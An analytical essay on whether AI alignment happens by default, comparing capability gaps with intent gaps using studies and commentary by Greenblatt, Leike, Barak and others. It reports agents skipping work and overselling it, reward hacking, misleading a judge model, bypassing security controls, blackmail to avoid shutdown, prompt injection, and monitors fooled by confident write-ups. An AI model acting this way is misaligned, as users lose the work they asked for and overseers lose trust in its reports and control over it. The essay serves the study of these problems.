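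The admissions are weak evidence of what the agent knew when it wrote the report. The question "did you complete the full instructions?" suggests that something is missing, and it prompts the agent to compare the instructions with its work, perhaps for the first time. Greenblatt thinks it is unclear whether the agent had ready access to the knowledge when it wrote the report. A useful control would be to ask the same question after the agent had done everything. If it then apologised for omissions it hadn't made, its earlier admissions would be poor evidence that it had known its work was incomplete.

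Greenblatt also says that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. The timing adds to that doubt, because part of the problem depended on how much context the agent had left to work with. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, which suggests that it had learned to wrap up before the software cut off or summarised its work. Opus 4.6, with a context window five times as large, tended to stop much later, though well before the window was full.

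But Greenblatt eventually found ways of instructing the agents that greatly reduced the skipping, though they slowed the work and caused some new problems. By the Codex test, the agents were already able to do at least some of what they had skipped. The evidence is one experienced user's impressions, without counts, from unusually difficult tasks that ran for a long time without supervision. Somebody who checks every step of an ordinary programming task would probably see much less skipping.

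### Doing too much and too little

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) found in *No More, No Less* that many agents do things nobody needed, which would be rare if agents simply leaned towards less work. They removed a necessary detail from the instruction for each of 89 command-line tasks and put it in a file or message that the agent would naturally encounter, next to an unrelated request such as creating a marker file or logging the session. A good agent would use the detail and ignore the request.

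The task alignment score multiplies two rates. One is how often an agent completes the task after seeing the necessary detail, counting only tasks it could solve with the original instruction. The other is how often the agent ignores the unrelated request after seeing it.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Used the detail | Ignored the request | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
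| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 was the most capable of the ten models tested and the best at using the missing detail, but it carried out the unrelated request nearly three-quarters of the time. It usually finished the user's task as well, so the request hadn't distracted it. Qwen3.6 35B solved fewer than half as many of the original tasks but ignored the request about twice as often, so the more capable model wasn't better at ignoring the request in this case.

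Claude Opus 4.7 is about as capable as GPT-5.5 and can ignore such requests, so a difference in training is a likely explanation. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 could have ignored them. Researchers could also ask GPT-5.5, in a new conversation, which of the two notes matters to the user's task. If it answered correctly nearly every time, it would satisfy the part of the Codex test about telling what the user wants. Even then, the case would be less clear than one in which the model broke a rule, because the user never told the agent to ignore notes in files.

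Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. Six defences against it mostly failed to solve the problem. They made agents less likely to carry out the unrelated request, but also less likely to use the detail they needed.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, found errors in the opposite direction. In their example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment has usually gone through, so an agent that does only what the user asked will charge customers twice. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks like this in software and research, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The user's first message covered at most two of them.

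Eight frontier models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points higher with the full list of requirements than with the partial instruction. The difference was 53 points even for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap remained when the models could submit up to four times, with complaints from a simulated user between attempts.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to how agents used evidence rather than to an inability to carry out the work. Some agents fixed the reported case but missed the rule behind it. Others never opened the record that would have settled the question, and some ran a test but ignored its output. An agent that doesn't open a record may be saving effort, or it may fail to recognize that the record matters.

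Models scored 16 to 34 points higher when told to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project than when told to follow it literally, so they had some latent ability to find the missing requirements. They still scored lower than they did with full information, and a capability gap in understanding probably explains part of that difference. Under the Codex test, a requirement that an agent failed to discover also can't count as an intent gap unless the agent could have told that the user needed it.

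Together, the two studies fit better with a tendency to follow written instructions literally than with a general tendency to avoid work, which can't explain both. The instructions may be a user's incomplete request or an irrelevant note in a file. Training that rewards compliance with explicit instructions might well produce this literal tendency. But the studies used different tasks and largely different models, so the connection is speculative.

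Accounts of individual incidents are harder to use. Mavali and colleagues describe an OpenAI report about an internal coding agent that got an "Access is denied" error, inferred that security controls might be blocking it, and tried to bypass them.

Such cases matter for safety, but they are poor evidence about the direction of errors in general. Companies are much more likely to publish accounts of agents that broke through a barrier than of agents that gave up too early. Published incidents would therefore show more overreach than giving up early, even if agents made both errors equally often.

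### When difficulty explains the direction

Some rules are harder than others for every model, so a limit on ability won't always scatter omissions evenly, as the test assumed it would. If the shop asked for exactly 50 words, an assistant that tried its best would break that rule far more often than the ban on naming competitors. Its errors would have a strong direction even though it had no competing aim. Direction indicates an intent gap only when the errors match what training rewarded and difficulty can't explain them.

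| | Training may have rewarded the failure | Training had no obvious reason to reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Complying is hard | Skipping the hard part of a research project | Missing an exact word count |
| Complying is easy | Leaving the skipped part out of the report | Occasionally omitting the shop's phone number |

The shop could control for difficulty by telling one assistant never to state a delivery date and another always to state one. Both rules are short, concern the same subject and require no counting, so an assistant with limited memory should forget them about equally often. If the first assistant breaks its rule in 20% of replies and the second in 2%, the errors lean towards giving customers a date. That could still be a habit from pretraining, since people who answer questions about deliveries usually mention a day. To separate the habit from a wish to please, the shop could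 test opposite rules about something that such replies usually mention but customers dislike hearing, such as a cancellation fee.

A harder problem is that outsiders rarely know what a developer rewarded. If they infer the reward from the errors, the errors will always seem to fit it. Greenblatt's explanation is open to this objection because he infers from the agents' behavior how they were trained.

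Researchers did know the reward when Llama 4 Maverick learned to mislead the judge model in AdvancedIF. That case shows a flawed reward can teach a model to give flattering reports. This makes Greenblatt's guess more credible, but it doesn't show that Claude's training had the same flaw.

Scattered errors don't rule out an intent gap either. Training might have led an assistant to give too little weight to system prompts as a whole. That assistant would break all of the shop's easy rules about equally often, and its record would look the same as that of an assistant that had forgotten them.

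## What each explanation implies for alignment by default

Alignment by default is the view that ordinary development of more capable models will produce models that do what people intend, without a special breakthrough. If it is right, the furniture shop can expect its assistant to stop promising Friday deliveries within a few releases, and much more powerful systems should also do what people ask of them. The optimistic argument has four premises:

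1. More capable models understand better what people want.
2. A model that understands what people want acts on it.
3. The remaining failures come from limits of memory and attention.
4. Those limits recede with scale.

If all four premises are true, sufficiently capable models will do what people intend. The weaker claim that models are becoming intent aligned requires only the premises about understanding and acting, because a model can try to do what its user wants and still fail.

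### How the explanations bear on the argument

A capability gap fits the optimistic argument well, because a better model might not have the limits that cause the failures. But it doesn't prove that scale will remove those limits. When Vasileva gave two Llama models twelve constraints at once, the larger one did hardly any better than the smaller. Some failures also have little to do with memory or attention. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 miscounted the words when it revised its sentences to match in length. The optimist can account for such failures by widening the third premise to cover limits of ability in general.

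A capability gap also leaves the premise about acting untested. If the shop's assistant has lost track of its rule about delivery dates, its reply is no evidence of whether it would have followed the rule if it had remembered it.

An intent gap is a counterexample to the premise that a model acts on what it understands. Under the Codex test, a failure counts as an intent gap only if the model could identify what the user wanted, so evidence that models are getting better at understanding people doesn't count against the intent-gap explanation.

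| Premise | If most failures are capability gaps | If most failures are intent gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models understand better | Doubtful where the model misread the rule | Supported |
| A model that understands acts on it | Untested | False in these cases |
| Failures come from limits of memory and attention | Largely true, if execution is included | False |
| Those limits recede with scale | Still to be shown | True or false, it doesn't help |

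### The evidence for optimism

The premise about understanding has the best support. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that leading AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played millions of games of Go against itself, which taught it nothing about what people care about. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of which concerns what people want and why. Developers can now describe a goal such as "happiness" in English, train a model on the description and measure the result, whereas before they had to define the goal in code, which nobody knew how to do.

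This makes the problem tractable but far from solved. Researchers can now study whether a model keeps to an intention under pressure or applies it in unfamiliar situations, but they may find that it doesn't.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job in December 2025, makes a stronger claim in *Alignment will happen by default*: "intent-alignment is basically happening", though he adds that he isn't fully convinced. He observes that models have become better at following developers' intentions as developers have applied more reinforcement learning, although many people expected this training to give models strange goals of their own.

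One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an experiment by Apollo Research in which a model acts as a stock trader. A colleague mentions an unannounced merger while warning about the risk of insider trading, and another says that everyone is counting on the model. The model buys the shares. He argues that it reasonably inferred that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. The rate of such trades fell almost to zero when the system prompt strongly discouraged them and rose almost to 100% when it strongly encouraged them.

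That result shows that the model could refrain, but not that it had misread its managers. The colleague's warning was in the conversation, so the model may have already understood the prohibition and given it more weight under the stronger prompt. Asking the model in a separate conversation what the managers wanted would help distinguish these explanations.

*Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model, quotes Anthropic's account of a test with the same ambiguity. The model was playing an airline's customer service agent under a policy that prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. When customers asked to change flights, it noticed that they could upgrade to a cabin class that allowed changes. The test required a refusal, so this counted as a failure. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any route to a change, the model stopped using the loophole.

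Mowshowitz considers the original behaviour aligned, since the model kept to the letter of the policy and helped the customer. The airline might disagree. But the rewritten policy added information about what the airline wanted, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already understood this. The optimist can fairly call the case a misunderstanding that a clearer sentence corrected, though somebody had to discover the loophole first. The furniture shop would have to anticipate that an assistant forbidden to promise a delivery date might say that the van will be in the customer's street on Friday.

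Garriga-Alonso also says that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, is rarer than he would have expected and that each release seems to reduce it. But more recently, in an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview still did this on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. This is hard to blame on memory or attention, because the instruction not to cheat is short and recent, and a model that can't do a task can say so.

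One objection to the optimistic reading is that current models may behave well only because they are too weak to gain much by behaving badly. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide such plans, and that their written reasoning, which researchers can read, is mostly honest. Tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, provide some support. AISI put several models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where they could have sabotaged safety research, and found no instance of sabotage. However, the models could reliably tell such tests from ordinary use when asked to, which makes their good behaviour in the tests weaker evidence.

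### What developers had to do

Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is also optimistic, but he gives targeted training much of the credit. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he recalls that the first models to receive heavy reinforcement learning worried him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rigged software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He says the internal memo he wrote about the problem in early 2025 didn't age well.

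Anthropic measures alignment with an automated audit. One model receives a scenario to investigate and tries to provoke the tested model into misbehaving, and a separate model judges the conversation. Leike calls the audit very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Claude models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

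Anthropic worked to stop behaviour such as the blackmail by preparing examples of good conduct, prompts for reinforcement learning and data for the reward model. Leike reports that the rate of such behaviour has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If this is right, larger size alone did not fix the problem, but the fix required no major discovery.

Leike adds that it would be easy to train an evil version of Claude that is just as intelligent. This is his judgement rather than an experimental result. If he is right, the evil version would understand people's wishes as well as the ordinary one does, which counts against the premise that understanding leads to action. Training must then be what made the ordinary version act on those wishes, and more understanding wouldn't have been a substitute.

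Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, takes a position between Leike's confidence and Greenblatt's worry. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, including in how well they follow their developers' specifications. But he thinks they aren't improving fast enough for the higher stakes that come with more capable systems. Suppose the next assistant breaks half as many rules but can also issue refunds, and a wrong refund costs the shop ten times as much as a wrong date. The shop's losses could still rise fivefold.

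Barak's graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions instead of plotting data. The correlation he describes doesn't show whether capability causes alignment, since the same companies work on both.

Barak wants researchers to find productive ways to use large amounts of computation to improve intent-following, honesty and monitoring, and he doesn't believe that alignment is missing one clever idea. His proposal complicates the fourth premise, because using computation to train a model to comply is both scaling and targeted training. Someone who says that "scale" will solve the problem may mean a larger pretrained model or a much larger version of the training that Leike describes, and evidence that one would work isn't evidence that the other would.

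A good result in a company's alignment tests may also be weak evidence that a model keeps all its rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, yet Goldstein and colleagues found that Opus 5 satisfied fewer constraints on whole documents than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic was looking mainly for dangerous behaviour, while the benchmark tested whether models followed formatting rules.

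### Two meanings of "default"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "default". It can mean that models will do what people intend without targeted training, because pretraining and greater size are enough. It can also mean that companies will get models to do so without a breakthrough, by applying familiar methods they would use anyway.

If only targeted training can close the intent gap, then the claim that alignment needs no targeted training is false, though it may still need no breakthrough. InstructGPT had already shown in 2022 that making a model larger was no substitute for post-training, and hardly anyone now proposes to sell an assistant without it.

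By "alignment by default", Garriga-Alonso means alignment without a breakthrough. He thinks pretraining teaches models what is good and bad, that further training quickly makes them act on it, and that developers should still do "all the obvious things for alignment". He concludes that existing tools will probably be enough. To refute him, a critic would have to show that the available training won't be enough or that companies won't do enough of it, not just that models need training to follow instructions.

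Whether companies will do enough depends partly on their incentives. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, told an audience in December 2025 that safe AI was possible but that companies wouldn't build it without regulation, according to Transformer. He thought they would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. No test of instruction following comes near to measuring that kind of reliability, since a model can do well on these tests while breaking one rule in a hundred.

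### Why a capability gap may be no comfort

A capability gap involves no competing aim, which people often find reassuring, but this matters less when the broken rule protects something important. A shop might tell an agent never to delete a customer's records without a manager's approval. If the agent loses that instruction when its software summarises the conversation, and then deletes the records, they are gone even though it had no competing aim. A second, independent check would probably catch a random error like this, but only if it was in place before the deletion.

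Limited ability can also hide what a stronger model would do. In the airline test, a less capable model might never have noticed that an upgrade made the booking changeable. It would have refused the customer and been scored as following the policy. Its successor would then seem less obedient, when it had actually become better at finding ways to please the customer.

As Hägele and colleagues warned, more capable models make fewer mistakes in pursuing an objective, including a badly specified one. A record of harmless, clumsy failures is therefore poor evidence that the failures of more powerful systems will be harmless.

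Optimists can reasonably answer that abilities have grown gradually, so developers should notice each new kind of misbehaviour while it is still minor. Leike similarly argues that safeguards can improve in step with the models. This reasoning depends on the misbehaviour being noticeable and on developers having enough time between models to correct it.

### Why an intent gap may be no cause for alarm

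An intent gap is usually less sinister than it sounds. The shop's assistant may promise Fridays because its training gave a little too much weight to pleasing customers and too little to following system prompts. Even Greenblatt, who thinks current models are misaligned in ordinary work, sees bad habits in them rather than a coherent hidden goal.

Ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to correct many such habits. A customer who stays at home on Friday for a sofa that never arrives will complain. The shop will complain to the developer or switch to a competitor, and the developer can collect examples of the failure and train against it. None of them has to care about AI safety. If the next assistant follows the rule as a result, an advocate of alignment by default can fairly count the case as support for their view, even though the original failure was an intent gap.

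This chain works because the broken promise becomes obvious on Friday. If nobody had found out, nobody would have complained and there would have been no new training. If customers who received false dates had also given higher ratings, training might have made the problem worse.

### Intentions that nobody can easily check

Much of the dispute about alignment by default therefore depends on how well people can check a model's work. Word limits and promised delivery dates are fairly easy to check. If the shop asks for a returns policy that is fair to customers and lawful in four countries, the result is harder to check, because lawyers may disagree about whether it's lawful and reasonable people will disagree about whether it's fair.

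A simple calculation shows why this affects training. Imagine that each training task has a difficult part. If the agent attempts that part and reports the outcome honestly, it succeeds with probability $s$ and earns a reward of 1, and otherwise earns 0. If it skips the part and claims to have done it, it earns 1 unless the grader catches the false claim, which happens with probability $c$. Honest work earns more on average only if

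$$s > 1 - c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad c > 1 - s$$

For honest attempts to earn more reward than false claims, the grader has to catch false claims more often than honest attempts fail. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, it has to catch more than 10% of false claims, but if they succeed only 20% of the time, it has to catch more than 80%. Graders therefore have to catch the largest share of false claims on the hardest tasks, which are often the hardest to judge. The agent doesn't need to work this out, because training strengthens whichever behaviour earned more reward.

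Developers can improve these odds. If a false claim that the grader catches costs the agent a penalty of $L$, the condition becomes

$$c > \frac{1-s}{1+L}$$

With a 20% success rate and a penalty of 3, catching just over 20% of false claims is enough. But the grader must distinguish false claims from honest mistakes, or it will also punish agents for attempting hard tasks. Developers can instead give some credit for honest reports of failure, but this may teach agents to give up too soon.

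*What is the alignment problem?*, Leike's 2022 essay, defines the hard problem of alignment as aligning systems on tasks that are difficult for humans to evaluate. Leike notes that AI progress lets models attempt harder tasks but doesn't extend the range of tasks that people understand. Training on human ratings then becomes unreliable, because people can't check everything a system does and the system might mislead them without their noticing.

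Leike still regarded the problem as unsolved in 2026. *Alignment is not solved* says that developers are working "on easy mode" while they can still read and understand what their models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise what he calls hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Their best guess at why is that the fuzzy tasks they had reliable answers for didn't benefit from reasoning, which made those tasks poor tests of methods that rely on it.

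### Whether the training will carry over

One reply from optimists is that a habit of following checkable rules may extend to intentions that nobody can check. The evidence on instruction training is mildly encouraging, since Pyatkin and colleagues' model improved on kinds of constraint it hadn't practised, though by much less than on kinds it had. But a program could check all of those constraints too, so the experiment only measures how well training transfers between checkable rules. Transfer from a word limit to a fair returns policy may be much harder.

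Another reply is that checking is usually easier than doing. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that this holds for many tasks people care about, including alignment research. It is true of the sofa reply, where anyone can spot a promised date in seconds. It is less true of the returns policy, because a lawyer checking that the policy is lawful in four countries must repeat much of the research that went into writing it.

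People can also use models as checkers. Barak argues that developers have kept improving alignment even after passing the point where reliable human supervision would be enough. He considers this perhaps the best news in AI safety, and thinks it is possible because models don't scheme or collude much, so they can be used to monitor one another.

Greenblatt had more mixed results with model reviewers. He writes in his essay for Redwood Research that they were often right but were sometimes fooled by confident write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Where the problems were worst, prompts and reviews that he had tailored to the case resolved about 80% of one problem and about half of a related one. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less well when its agents had been reviewed regularly, presumably because the work had adapted to the reviews.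 These are one user's estimates, but they suggest that a review helps most when similar reviews haven't shaped the system under review.

### Greenblatt's forecasts

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he had described, such as stopping early and overselling the result, would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. That includes about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated.

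The forecasts are more ambitious than they look because they apply to tasks that will be as hard for 2027 models as Greenblatt's were for the models he used. He finds that misbehaviour is most common near the limit of what a model can do, so a new model that behaves perfectly on last year's tasks might still misbehave on this year's harder ones.

He also thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check. He means conceptually confusing work where experts often disagree, programs can't verify the result, and checking may not be much easier than doing the work. Leike's argument, which relies on checking being easy, is weakest for this kind of work.

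If these forecasts are right, alignment by default is largely right about software and customer service but wrong about the most difficult research. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix the failures that users notice and developers can measure. If companies do this by collecting better examples for commercially useful tasks that are fairly easy to verify, safety research may benefit little. If they instead find general methods that make a model apply good habits everywhere, he thinks this could solve most or all of the problem, provided that the models aren't deliberately working against their developers.

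His forecasts don't depend on which explanation of the failures is correct, so a good outcome by April 2027 would settle that question only if the developers had changed one thing at a time and disclosed what they changed.

Other researchers who worry about the future are more impressed by current models. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, grants in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also argues that the nature of language models has reduced the risk, but guesses that only 10% to 20% of the necessary work is done. Greenblatt's impression probably differs partly because his tasks are unusually demanding, while someone who mostly chats with a model sees it do work that is easy to check.

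### Honest mistakes

Suppose developers close every intent gap, so that models always try their best to do what people want. One objection to the usual practice of worrying more about intent gaps is that the remaining capability gaps might be more dangerous. People can tell when a model isn't trying, because it skips things on easy tasks. But a model that tries hard and isn't capable enough may produce flawed work that convinces its users, its reviewers and, insofar as a model can be convinced, itself.

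This matters most for safety research, which several companies hope to hand over to AI systems. If a model honestly but wrongly concludes that the next generation is safe to release, its good intentions don't help. Its users also can't rely on it to express doubt, because it may have no sign that anything is wrong. Greenblatt thinks something like this is the most likely outcome around the time AI systems fully automate AI research. He calls it "Slopolis", a world in which highly capable systems do poor work that looks good, and says the main cause could be a lack of either alignment or capability.

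The objection reverses the usual ranking of the two gaps, and it is right that a visible problem attracts more effort. But an intent gap isn't always visible. A model that has learned to make its work look good will hide its failures best on the same hard tasks. It may also hide them more effectively than a model that is only mistaken, because honest errors don't systematically fall where a reviewer is likely to miss them. With the intent gap closed, people would at least have a model that discloses the doubts it has.

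Scale may also reduce honest mistakes, as the fourth premise says, but nobody can confirm this on tasks that can't be checked. A developer could see a model's safety research become more fluent, detailed and persuasive with each release without being able to tell whether it was also becoming more accurate.

Leike argues that researchers will be able to follow the work of an automated colleague at about their own level because the work is in their own field, and that they can ask models to replicate the most interesting findings many times. A reader replied under *Alignment is not solved* that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, will tend to share theirs. In Vasileva's retries, a model's five answers to the same prompt tended to fail together, which supports the reader's point.

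Developers could estimate how often models' confident, well-argued conclusions are wrong by testing the models on safety questions that researchers have already settled, without giving them the answers. The models must not have seen the answers in training, which rules out most published work. Settled questions are also probably easier to check than the ones researchers would most like to hand over to models.
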